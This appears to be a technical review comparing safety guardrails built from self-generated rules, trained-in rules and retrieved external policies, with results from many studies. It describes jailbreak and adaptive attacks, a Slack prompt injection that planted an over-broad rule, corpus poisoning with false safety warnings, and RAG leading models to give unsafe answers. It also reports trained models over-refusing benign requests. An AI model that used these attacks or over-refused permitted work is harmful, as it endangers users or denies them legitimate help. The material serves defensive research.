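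The harm a wrong rule can do depends on what it controls. A bad rule about an obscure jailbreak may never affect a legitimate user, but one about payments could stop a company's work within the hour. A wrong "allow" rule could release private data, which can't be undone. An operator could let narrow restrictions take effect immediately, with an expiry date, but have someone approve "allow" rules and any rule that affects common actions before they take effect. None of these studies tested this approach.

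Reviewing every rule soon becomes impractical. One SISF run produced 240 policies from 520 harmful requests, a number that a busy service could receive in a day. Reviewing those policies at five minutes each would take 20 hours, and much of that time would go to policies that rarely matter. Of the 159 policies that SISF learned from the first 260 requests, only 45 matched any of the next 260. Sangfor's team reviews the failure and leaves the thousands of training examples to automated checks, so it spends about two hours on each kind of threat, or roughly 30 hours for all 15. Merging similar rules, as SED does, would also leave less to review.

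Ming and colleagues deliberately keep the human confirmation, partly to make the process harder to poison. This benefit is plausible, but they did not test it against an attacker. Slater likewise did not measure whether people using the dashboard find the bad policies. A reviewer who saw only the Slack attack and the resulting rule might well have approved the rule, so reviewers also need to see legitimate requests like those the broadness check generates.

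## Should the rules stay as text or be trained into the model?

Sangfor's guardrail trains each new lesson into a classifier instead of storing it as text. Developers can also train the rules in a self-generated store into the model that answers users, until it follows the rules without seeing them in its prompt. The trained model keeps much of the protection. But in the closest comparison available, a model trained to follow a rule refused far more legitimate requests than the same model did with the rule in its prompt.

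### How a rule gets into the weights

The internalisation step in SGASA starts with responses the model gave when its own guideline was in the prompt. Ordinary code filters these, keeping only refusals of harmful requests and real answers to benign ones. The researchers then train the model to give the remaining responses to the original requests without the guideline.

This is supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's weights to make a set of example answers more likely. For a request $x$ and an answer $y$ that the model wrote with the guideline in view, training reduces

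$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. The guideline doesn't appear in this expression, so the weights have to supply what the guideline supplied before.

A second stage uses preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. The fine-tuned model answers each request several times without the guideline, and the researchers pair a correct answer with an incorrect one. If every answer is wrong, they can put the guideline back in the prompt to get a correct one. Requests that the model always gets right produce no pairs, so this stage focuses on the model's remaining mistakes.

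### What training kept and what it lost

Wang, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen3 on 200 harmful and 200 benign examples derived from WildJailbreak, then added 240 preference pairs. The table shows the results on WildJailbreak's test prompts.

| Version | 8B: safe on harmful requests | 8B: benign requests not refused | 14B: safe on harmful requests | 14B: benign requests not refused |
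|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no guideline | 48.6% | 96.7% | 52.4% | 96.2% |
| Untrained, guideline in the prompt | 95.7% | 96.2% | 92.4% | 96.2% |
| Fine-tuned, no guideline | 90.0% | 83.3% | 94.3% | 80.9% |
| Preference stage added, no guideline | 87.6% | 84.3% | 94.3% | 81.9% |

Fine-tuning raised the overall score, the average of the two rates, by 14.1 points on the 8B model and 13.3 on the 14B. Putting the guideline in the prompt had raised it by 23.4 and 20.0 points, so training kept about 60% of the gain on the 8B model and 67% on the 14B. Over-refusal accounts for most of the shortfall on the 8B model and all of it on the 14B. The 8B model refused 3.8% of benign prompts with the guideline in the prompt and 16.7% after training.

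WildJailbreak's benign prompts are a hard test because they closely resemble jailbreaks. The fine-tuned models refused only 4.4% and 1.2% of the harmless but alarming-sounding requests in XSTest. Human scores for the fine-tuned models' WildJailbreak answers differed from the automatic scores by 0.069 on average, about half the gain. The improvement is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

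The training also helped against disguises it hadn't covered. On MaliciousEducator, where a teacher asks for an overview of a crime, the 8B model's overall score rose from 0.533 to 0.878. On HarmBench, attack success fell from 63% to 41% for the 8B model and from 60% to 33% for the 14B model.

The fine-tuned 8B model refused to write the farewell scene with the shape-shifting creature. It wrote the scene after the preference stage, but across the whole test set that stage raised the share of benign prompts answered by only one percentage point.

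### More examples, more refusals

Wang, Zhu and colleagues also varied the amount of fine-tuning data. The 8B model handled 62.9% of harmful requests safely with the smallest training set and 98.1% with the largest, while the 14B model improved from 67.1% to 99.0%. But both models refused many more benign prompts once the training set grew beyond 150 to 200 examples of each kind. The 8B model scored best overall with 200 examples of each kind, and the 14B model with 150.

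A likely reason for this is that the untrained models already answered about 96% of benign prompts. The benign examples therefore mostly taught them to keep doing the same, while about half of the harmful ones required a change, always towards refusal. The researchers didn't test this explanation, but a surplus of harmful examples can't be the cause, because each set held equal numbers of both kinds. Whatever the cause, a developer who watched only the attack figures would keep adding data well past the best point.

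### Attackers who adapt

Wang, Zhu and colleagues ran two searches against each model, because fixed test prompts don't show what happens when an attacker adjusts to the trained model. The searches used about 12 queries for each of 100 harmful requests. One rewrote a readable jailbreak wrapped around the request, and the other added fragments of instructions to the end.

| Attack success | Untrained | Fine-tuned | Preference stage added |
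|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, rewritten wrapper | 76% | 51% | 46% |
| 8B, added fragments | 84% | 58% | 65% |
| 14B, rewritten wrapper | 54% | 28% | 51% |
| 14B, added fragments | 82% | 57.6% | 64% |

Between 28% and 58% of attacks succeeded even against the best trained model in each setting, and a determined attacker could send many more than 12 queries. The preference stage made the model easier to attack in three of the four settings. The comparison doesn't include an untrained model with the guideline in its prompt, so it can't show whether text or training resists these attacks better.

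### Reasoning borrowed from a stronger model

Two methods from February 2025 also train models to reason about safety, but a stronger model supplies the reasoning. The first is Safety Reasoning with Guidelines, which Wang, Qin and colleagues used to train Llama on GPT-4o's reasoning. Before training, one model checked that the reasoning followed the human-written guidelines, and another checked that the answer was a refusal.

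When the training set grew from 800 harmful requests to 5,000, the success rate of persuasion attacks on the 8B model fell from 72% to 44% with this method, but rose from 84% to 92% when the training answers were short refusals. The larger set also contained more helpful examples, so the improvement can't be attributed to the harmful requests alone. Scores on coding, mathematics and tool use held up, but the researchers didn't test harmless requests that resemble attacks, so they could have missed a rise in over-refusal like SGASA's.

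For the second method, Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-to-Defend*, took reasoning from a 70B version of DeepSeek-R1. A guardrail model helped to label each step as safe, unsafe or in need of rethinking. The student model learned to reproduce the reasoning and to predict the label at the end of each step. An extra training term makes the right label $t^+$ more likely than its opposite $t^-$ by reducing

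$$-\log \sigma\big(\log p(t^+) - \log p(t^-)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. PAIR's success rate fell from 52% to 1% on Llama-3-8B and from 62% to 0% on Qwen2-7B. On Vicuna-7B, hand-written jailbreaks fell only from 92% to 37%, but without the step labels they would still have succeeded 82% of the time.

These attacks used prompts that were prepared in advance and not tuned to the trained models. After training, the Llama and Vicuna models tended to refuse harmless requests more often, while the Qwen and Mistral models hardly changed. *Reasoning-to-Defend* shows that safety reasoning can be taught, but it provides no evidence that a model can teach itself, because both the reasoning and the labels came from other models.

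### Safe answers with unsafe habits

Reasoning from a stronger model can also carry flaws into the student. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B model on DeepSeek-R1's answers to jailbreaks, after filtering out the unsafe ones. The success rate of PAIR, a jailbreak attack, fell only from 66% to 54%. The researchers found five flawed patterns in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

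- It never recognised that the request was harmful.
- It wavered over whether to fulfil the harmful request itself.
- It rejected the harmful request but wavered over the framing, such as whether to adopt the persona that the jailbreak asked for.
- It added harmful details while thinking.
- It decided to refuse and then answered anyway.

The filter removed many examples of the other patterns, but mostly let through wavering over the framing, which isn't harmful in itself. The share of training data with this wavering doubled from 33% to 66%. The researchers then compared training sets of 250 examples each. Removing the other four patterns brought no improvement, but when they also removed the wavering, attack success fell from 45% to 21%.

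Only 6.6% of the original answers were free of all five patterns, so filtering would discard nearly all of them. Zhang, Loye and colleagues instead rewrote the prompt that DeepSeek-R1 answered, telling it to refuse harmful requests at once and not to consider other ways of fulfilling them, even in fiction. Training on the new data instead of the original reduced PAIR's success rate, averaged over four models, from 63% to 13%. Refusals of harmless XSTest requests rose from about 2% to 7.5%, even though the training data included 100 other requests from the same benchmark. When the researchers left those 100 out, the 7B model refused up to 54.7% of harmless requests.

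SGASA would probably let the same flaw through, because its code keeps or drops an answer based on whether it refuses. A refusal would pass even if the model first debated at length whether to play the persona. A developer who trains on self-generated answers should check the reasoning as well as the outcome.

### Whose answers should the model learn from?

Training on a stronger model's answers can also weaken a model's general reasoning, which researchers call the safety tax. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) trains the model on its own answers instead. The method tells the model that a request is harmful and that it should refuse, filters its answers with Llama Guard, and then trains it on the same requests and the filtered answers without that instruction. On Qwen3-4B, the share of harmful answers on HarmBench fell from 38.2% to 9.6%, and the average reasoning score rose from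 74.5% to 77.2%. Training on DeepSeek-R1's answers resulted in 43.7% harmful answers and a reasoning score of 73.9%.

On one 8B model, training on 1,000 answers selected from a larger teacher improved safety more than training on self-generated answers, but it also reduced reasoning ability more. The mismatch between teacher and student seems to contribute to such reasoning losses. Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning score fell 22.6 points when it learned from the answers of a similarly sized DeepSeek model. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also found larger losses when the training text was less like the model's own writing.

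The instruction in the prompt is essential. When Lee and colleagues left it out, they kept a request only if the model answered it safely five times out of five. A request that the model handles safely half the time passes that test about 3% of the time, so the training set consisted mostly of requests the model already handled well, and training on it did not improve Qwen3-8B.

The wording of a rule also matters, and a developer can test it before training. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, measured how often each candidate instruction turned an unsafe answer into a safe one. The rate ranged from 9% to 78% among the instructions they then used for training. In all three models they tested, a higher rate led to a less harmful trained model, so a rule that rarely corrects unsafe answers as text is a poor candidate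 for training.

### Text and weights compared

| | Rule kept as text | Rule trained in | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt length | Adds text to each request that uses it | Adds none | Follows from the design |
| Inspection | Operators can read the rule | Operators have to infer it from behaviour | Mostly argued |
| Reversibility | Operators edit or delete one entry | Developers retrain or restore an older version | Argued |
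| Transfer | Another model can read the same text | Needs a compatible model or new training | Partly measured |
| A wrong rule | Lasts until every copy is out of use | May last after the text is gone | Argued, with indirect measurements |

Training a rule into the model saves it from having to read the rule with every request, but each revision then requires more training. SGASA's guidelines could run to 3,072 tokens, which adds up quickly on a busy service. ThinkSafe took about three hours to generate data for a 0.6B model and train it, and a developer would have to repeat that for each new version. Training therefore makes most sense for a rule that many requests need and that seldom changes, though none of these studies compared the total resources each approach requires.

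Developers can keep the guideline that produced the training data, but it may describe the trained model badly. SGASA's 8B guideline caused few wrongful refusals when given to the model as text, but the model trained on it refused more than four times as many benign prompts, an increase that reading the guideline would not have revealed.

Undoing a lesson is also harder once it is trained in. SGASA's training adds a small set of extra weights, which developers can detach to restore the old model, but this removes everything the model learned in that round. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) notes that later fine-tuning can change trained-in safety, so it can also be lost by accident.

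Text has the better record of transferring between models. The guideline that Qwen3-8B wrote averaged 0.946 on WildJailbreak across all three model sizes, ahead of the 14B model's guideline at 0.918. *SafeGene* (2026) packages trained safety as a reusable add-on, but the add-on works only on models with a compatible architecture. Text can also fail to transfer. Outside safety, *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) found that small models did worse with a larger model's lessons in their prompts but better when trained on them.

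Detailed rules may be especially hard to train in. *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (2026) compared a fine-tuned 26B model with a system that keeps its rules outside the model and checks images against them. The system with external rules did better on both food and construction safety, and its lead was larger on food safety, where the rules are more numerous and specific. The paper argues that a fixed training set covers fewer of the relevant conditions as rules become more detailed. But these rules came from regulations, and the system turned them into executable checks, so the result is weak evidence about plain-text rules written by a model.

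A wrong rule could be the most serious problem. If a developer trained a model on SED's over-broad rule about channel membership, deleting the entry would no longer stop the refusals. None of these studies trained in a wrong rule and then tried to remove it. The closest evidence is *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026), which found that 12 models often kept following learned safety rules after new information had reversed which action was safe. They did this 17.4 percentage points more often than with comparable common-sense rules. Some of this rigidity may be useful, since a model that doesn't readily accept a user's claims about the situation is harder to manipulate.

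Developers can combine the two forms. A new written rule against PAIR helped the 8B model that Wang, Qin and colleagues had trained to reason about safety, but it didn't help the model with refusal training alone. This suggests training the model to check requests for harm in general, and keeping specific rules as text while they are still likely to change. Developers who do both should test the model with and without the text, as *When Context Returns* (2026) does. Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested their trained models only without the guideline, so we don't know whether putting it back would have reduced the extra refusals.

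## When is an external corpus the better source?

An external corpus is the better source when the deciding fact comes from outside the model and somebody keeps a reliable record of it. A rule can only contain what its writer knew, whether it is stored as text or in a model's weights. Studying a model's failures can reveal that it falls for role-play, but not that a privacy law changed last month. A self-generated store is better when the relevant knowledge is how this particular model fails.

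RAG tends to make a system safer when a guardrail uses it to fetch policies, past attacks or facts about a substance before deciding whether to allow a request. But it can make a system less safe when an assistant uses it to fetch ordinary documents to answer a request, even if the corpus is the same.

### Looking up what is dangerous

Luo, Cao and colleagues used Wikipedia to recognise dangerous requests in *Dynamic Guided and Domain Applicable Safeguards for Enhanced Security* (2024). Their system, G4D (Guide for Defense), addresses cases where a model knows a fact but doesn't act on it. For example, GPT-4o could describe the anthrax bacterium but still explained how to culture it.

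G4D makes up to three model calls before the main model answers. The first identifies the user's aim and the key substance, and the system then fetches the closest match from Wikipedia. If the request looks unsafe, the second rewrites it to remove any jailbreak wording. The third combines the user's aim with the fetched text and writes guidance on how to respond.

The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini on 150 dangerous chemical and biological agents, and on harmless questions about 60 everyday substances.

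| Defence | Attack success | Helpfulness on harmless questions (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.3% | 4.80 |
| Fixed safety reminder | 0.7% | 2.70 |
| Examples of refusals | 0% | 1.62 |
| Analysis of the user's intention | 0% | 1.02 |
| G4D | 0% | 4.45 |

G4D's advantage over the other defences was that it stayed helpful, but the text it fetched from Wikipedia may not be the reason. In a test on Vicuna-13B, an older open model, removing that text hardly changed helpfulness (3.21 with the text and 3.17 without), though it raised attack success on the dangerous agents from 1.3% to 10.0%. Removing the guidance that the model wrote raised attack success to 36.0%, so the model's own analysis of the external facts mattered more for stopping attacks than the facts themselves.

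Luo, Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the lookup adds delay, that a single result can miss something important, and that anyone can edit Wikipedia.

### Retrieving policies

Newer guardrails retrieve rules that people wrote for the purpose. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) judges a model's answer by staging a debate. It searches a set of policy documents for the passages closest to the answer. One model call then produces an argument that the answer breaks the policy or could cause harm, and another produces a defense. After two rounds, a judge scores policy risk and practical risk, each from 1 to 3. A total of 5 or 6 counts as unsafe, 4 as borderline, and anything lower as safe.

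CourtGuard averaged 87% accuracy across the benchmarks, compared with 86% for WildGuard, a trained classifier that retrieves no documents. Retrieval therefore added little accuracy on familiar kinds of harm. The choice of documents mattered more, as this table of accuracy scores shows.

| Model and benchmark | No retrieval | MLCommons policy | MLCommons and OpenAI policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, JailJudge | 81.7% | 84.0% | 88.7% |
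| gpt-oss-20b, HarmBench | 78.1% | 80.0% | 85.2% |
| Llama-3-70B, JailJudge | 83.3% | 82.3% | 87.0% |
| Llama-3-70B, HarmBench | 81.9% | 82.4% | 85.7% |

Retrieving only from the policy of MLCommons, an industry body that publishes AI safety benchmarks, did not improve Llama's scores over using no retrieval. Adding OpenAI's usage policies raised all four scores by 3 to 5 points. The version without retrieval may also have lacked the debate, so the comparison between one policy and two is cleaner.

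The main benefit of retrieving a policy is that operators can replace it without retraining. When Suleymanov and colleagues replaced CourtGuard's safety policies with Wikipedia's policy on vandalism, CourtGuard classified 90 of 100 edits correctly, compared with 86 for the same base model without the policy. But gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that OpenAI trained to follow whatever policy is in its prompt, also scored 90. If a policy is short enough to include in the prompt in full, an operator may not need retrieval.

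CourtGuard also handled 33 privacy and copyright cases using the text of European law. A legal expert agreed with it on 31 of them (93.9%). The expert reviewed CourtGuard's reasoning and verdicts instead of deciding each case independently, which may have made agreement more likely.

A guardrail can also apply a new policy without new examples. *PolicyMem* (2026) describes a guardrail that stores policies in an expandable memory. After its developers added an unfamiliar set of policies with no labelled examples, it reached 92% of the detection performance of a version trained on that set and the other policy sets.

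A model given the right text may still apply it incorrectly. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested ten leading language models and five guard models on applying policies in their prompts. The models were far from reliable, especially when one rule depended on another or when the policy defined new concepts, both of which are common in laws. Checking one rule at a time helped, which suggests that operators should split a complicated policy into separate tests.

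### Retrieving labelled cases

Some guardrails retrieve past cases instead. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes one such content filter at Meta. Operators could correct it quickly by adding examples to its library, and its accuracy improved as the library grew.

*Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to new jailbreaks. Its system, SCR, starts with 50,000 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. When somebody identifies a new style of jailbreak, SCR adds examples of it, paired with safe replies that a model writes. For each user request, SCR puts the four closest pairs in the prompt.

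In the main test, the researchers added 100 examples of each new style and measured attack success on three models of 7B or 8B.

| Jailbreak | No defence | Fixed examples of refusals | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeleton Key | 53.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| ReNeLLM | 58.3% | 20.3% | 9.7% |
| Translation into Marathi | 13.3% | 1.7% | 0% |

With only 8 to 16 examples of Skeleton Key or ReNeLLM in the collection, far fewer than 100, the search found the right kind nearly every time.

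SCR can learn about an attack that has never succeeded against the model it protects, whereas SED can learn about one only after it succeeds. An external corpus is therefore especially useful for attacks that have already been used elsewhere. But SCR's examples show only refusals, and Chen, Wei and colleagues tested its effect on legitimate work only with mathematics, programming and general knowledge, so its effect on harmless requests that resemble attacks is unknown.

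### When ordinary documents make a model less safe

The second use of RAG has a different risk. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models. The models answered each question once from memory and once using five Wikipedia paragraphs retrieved for that question. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 0.3% of the time from memory and 9.2% of the time with the paragraphs.

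Harmful documents explain only a small part of this increase. Two models checked the paragraphs, and only 5.3% of the sets contained one that both judged unsafe. With an unsafe paragraph in the set, Llama gave unsafe answers 31.5% of the time. With only safe paragraphs, it still did so 7.9% of the time. Safe sets were so much more common that they accounted for most of the unsafe answers:

$$\frac{0.947 \times 0.079}{0.947 \times 0.079 + 0.053 \times 0.315} \approx 82\%$$

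An and colleagues read a sample of these answers and found that the model sometimes put harmless information to harmful use. For instance, it used a paragraph about police tracking vehicles by GPS to advise somebody on evading pursuit. In other cases, it added dangerous details from memory, despite an instruction to use only the documents.

The researchers suspect that safety training is a partial cause. Models mostly learn from it to refuse questions that come without documents, whereas in RAG they have to summarise sources. A model may treat the request as an ordinary summary, answer it, and add information it learned in training. This fits the finding that a single document could change a model's behaviour, but the researchers did not test the explanation directly.

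The effect varied widely between models. With safe documents, GPT-4o's unsafe answers rose from 3.6% to 11.4%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%. Gemma-7B seemed to become slightly safer, but it was poor at using documents, refusing 22% of harmless questions even though the documents contained the answer.

### Does the answer have to be in the documents?

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) separated several possible causes in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. Their test had no search step. They gave five open models 346 harmful questions, each with either no documents, an article containing the answer, articles on the same topic without the answer, or random articles on subjects such as birds and gardens. They counted a response as harmful if at least two of three safety classifiers flagged it.

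All five models gave the most harmful responses when the article contained the answer. When the articles covered the same topic but didn't contain the answer, Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave harmful responses about as often as they did without documents, or less often. Phi-4 gave them slightly more often than without documents, and only Qwen2.5-7B remained much more harmful. One of its responses included a statement that the documents lacked the information needed to disperse a chemical agent, but then listed steps anyway.

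Random articles led to the fewest harmful responses, so a longer prompt doesn't explain the problem by itself. But this result can make a model look safer than it is. Many models declined only because the articles didn't contain the answer, and a better search might have found an article that did.

These results narrow the earlier finding without overturning it. The two studies define a safe document differently. An and colleagues asked whether a paragraph was unsafe, while Indira Saravanan and Fraser checked whether the articles could answer the question. The paragraph on GPS tracking could be rated safe under An and colleagues' definition and still help somebody evade the police. Some of Llama's 7.9% may therefore have come from documents that were rated safe but contained useful information. The model versions, questions and safety classifiers also differed, so the size of this effect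 is unknown.

A model's safety score without retrieved documents is a poor predictor of its safety with them. Wikipedia helped G4D recognise dangerous substances, but it also contained answers to harmful questions. Whether the text helps or harms safety depends on what the system has the model do with it. Neither study tested retrieved safety rules, so neither shows that putting a safety policy in the prompt makes a model less safe.

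### Noise and hostile text

An external corpus can also contain bad material. Liang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRAG*, tested four kinds on 100 questions about Chinese news.

- **Partial answers.** Many passages repeat one true point and crowd out the rest of the answer.
- **Conflicts.** A passage changes a fact slightly so that it contradicts a correct source.
- **Hidden advertising.** A product recommendation sits inside an otherwise reliable passage.
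- **False safety warnings.** A notice claims that the sources are badly distorted and tells the model to refuse.

Partial answers, conflicts, advertising and false warnings all made the answers worse, and no component was best against all four. A search that combined two methods and then reranked the results resisted partial answers best, but it was more vulnerable to conflicts. A filter that checked passages for relevance did almost nothing against advertising or false warnings. Compressing the passages removed both but also lost details the model needed to give a full answer or resolve a conflict.

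The false warnings are particularly relevant to a safety corpus because they look like the rules it is supposed to contain, so a filter may keep them and a model may follow them. As in the Slack attack on SED, the result is needless refusals, but here the attacker also chooses the exact wording.

These tests were severe because in three of the four, the attacker controlled one of the two passages the model received. When Liang and colleagues placed partial answers in the full collection, the search missed about half of them. A large corpus therefore offers some protection, and operators can get much more by restricting who may add to it. An approved policy collection should be far harder to poison than Wikipedia.

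### Can a model write the document it needs?

Earlier research on ordinary questions supports using self-generated knowledge. *Generate Rather Than Retrieve* (2022) found that text a model wrote for itself could replace retrieved text on some factual tasks. This makes sense for facts that appeared often in the model's training data. Writing them out first may help the model use them, just as SAGE's instruction to check for harm helped a model use what it had already learned.

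It works much less well when the model doesn't know the answer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser also gave their five models 1,000 harmless questions from MIRAGE, a benchmark for RAG. The models answered 4% to 10% correctly from memory and 82% to 92% with a document containing the answer. If a model had written its own background text for these questions, the text would probably have contained many of the same errors. (A benchmark for RAG may favour questions that models can't answer unaided, so the gap could be smaller elsewhere.)

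Retrieval lost much of this advantage when the researchers added distracting documents, which cut accuracy to 20–33%. A corpus helps only if retrieval supplies the right text and the model can distinguish it from irrelevant text.

An error in a stored safety rule can affect later requests, while one in background text usually affects only a single answer. Suleymanov and colleagues raise a related concern that guardrails that reason from memory may invent safety facts or follow the model's general habits instead of the operator's policy. Self-written rules are therefore safest when they describe something the system can observe, such as how an attack worked.

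### Comparing the two sources

| | Self-generated store | External corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Failures that the system noticed | Anything its authors recorded, including attacks on others |
| Freshness | Can add a lesson soon after a failure | As current as its last update |
| Provenance | An episode and a model's verdict | Can name an author, a date and a legal basis |
| Noise | False verdicts and over-broad rules | Irrelevant, partial or conflicting passages |
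| Poisoning | An attacker can choose what happens in an episode | An attacker with access can choose the wording |
| Running cost | Model calls to judge episodes and write rules | People's time to maintain and approve documents |
| Fit to the model's failures | Close, if the judge is right | General, unless people select for those failures |

Both approaches usually require a search and a longer prompt. SCR increased the time for one benchmark run from 48.9 to 81.4 seconds, with 13.3 seconds of the increase coming from the search and 19.2 from the longer prompts. A self-generated store that adds four equally long examples would have about the same overhead. SCR's search model also needed 29 GB of graphics memory, although a smaller one would need less.

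The guard's design can add more computation than the choice of source. CourtGuard makes four model calls for its two-round debate and a fifth for the judge, in addition to the search. An operator could run the same debate with rules the model wrote itself, or put a retrieved policy into a single prompt.

No published study appears to have compared a self-generated safety store with an external corpus at equal prompt length and equal total cost. In the closest comparison, SED beat SafeHarbor, which uses externally sourced rules, on four of the five main tests. However, only SED kept learning during each test, and the two also write and select rules differently. Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared self-written guidelines with OpenAI's fixed policy, which didn't involve a search.

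A fair experiment would use the same model, search method and rule format throughout, with perhaps 600 tokens of safety text for every request. It would compare at least five versions:

1. no added text
2. irrelevant text of the same length
3. entries from the external corpus
4. entries from the self-generated store
5. half from each source

The irrelevant text would show whether a longer prompt alone changes behaviour. A sixth version, with a short fixed reminder padded to the same length, would show how much of the benefit comes from just telling the model to think about safety. The comparison should also count the judge's work on harmless episodes and the hours people spend writing, labelling and approving documents for each version.

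The test requests should include familiar jailbreaks, new styles, questions that depend on a recent change in the rules, and harmless requests that resemble attacks. Results should be reported separately for each group, because an average could hide that each source works best on different requests. The experiment should then add the same number of wrong entries to both sources and measure how much the results get worse with each.

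It would also need many more requests than most studies in this field use. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between attack success rates of 10% and 15%, at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs roughly

$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.15 \times 0.85)}{0.05^2} \approx 680$$

independent harmful requests. Giving every version the same requests could reduce this number, but a self-generated store would also need several complete runs, because one bad early lesson can affect everything that follows.

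### A new jailbreak style

If an attack first appears in an operator's own system, a self-generated store can cover it before any external corpus does. The model writing the entry should also receive a harmless request with the same framing, as in MEMBRANE.

If the attack has already hit other systems, the operator should add outside examples instead of waiting for the model to fail. SCR's search results suggest that about a dozen examples may be enough for lookup to find them. The model can then add lessons about any variants that still get through.

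### A changed law

When a rule changes, the operator should take the new rule from the official text, because the model's own past refusals may seem to support the old one. The corpus should record the date the new text takes effect, and lookup should exclude the old text from that date onward.

Because models are bad at handling rules that depend on one another, someone with legal knowledge should divide the law into separate checks, including its exceptions. A self-generated store can then record where the model misapplies the law, such as when it keeps overlooking an exemption for medical research. The entry for that mistake should cite the exemption rather than restate it from memory.

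### A hospital's privacy rule

Suppose a hospital allows nurses to read the records of patients on their own ward. The guardrail should get this rule from the hospital's policy, but to apply it, the guardrail also needs a list of who is working on the ward tonight. It should look that up in the staffing system for each request, because a list kept in a stored rule would soon be out of date.

Users' reports can then help with cases the policy leaves unclear, such as a patient who is moving between wards. Kim and colleagues designed LiSA for settings like this, where reports are too rare to justify repeated retraining. A privacy officer should still approve any new rule that allows access, in case the reports contain the same mistake. The rules should also leave out patients' details.

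### Self-written entries that cite an approved policy

An operator can combine the two sources by requiring every self-written entry to cite a clause in an approved policy. The policy defines what is allowed, and the entry describes how this model tends to get that wrong.

1. After a failure, the writer proposes an entry and names the clause and version that support it.
2. Ordinary code checks that the clause exists and is in force.
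3. A separate model call compares the entry with the clause and tests both on harmless requests.
4. A person reviews entries that allow something new, affect common actions or have no suitable clause.
5. Lookup puts the entry and its clause in the prompt together.
6. When a clause changes, the system suspends every entry that cites it until each passes the checks again.

Checking entries against company policy could have caught SED's over-broad rule about adding people to channels. Suppose the policy lets managers add colleagues but forbids the agent to follow instructions it finds in messages. An entry that blocks every addition would conflict with the managers' permission, while one that blocks only injected requests would be consistent with the whole policy.

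*Carolina Guide* (2026) describes a university policy assistant with a similar requirement. Its substantive answers must contain a minimum number of citations, and a guardrail checks each draft, correcting minor violations and rejecting major ones. But the assistant cites policies in its answers and doesn't use them to approve rules it will follow later.

A citation can't prove that an entry is correct. The writer may cite a real clause that doesn't support its rule, and the model that checks it may make the same mistake. New jailbreaks are also difficult to cover, because no policy lists every disguise. The policy would need a general clause, like SED's preamble, about judging the task rather than its framing. Entries about particular tricks could cite that clause, but the decision about the action would still depend on a more specific clause.
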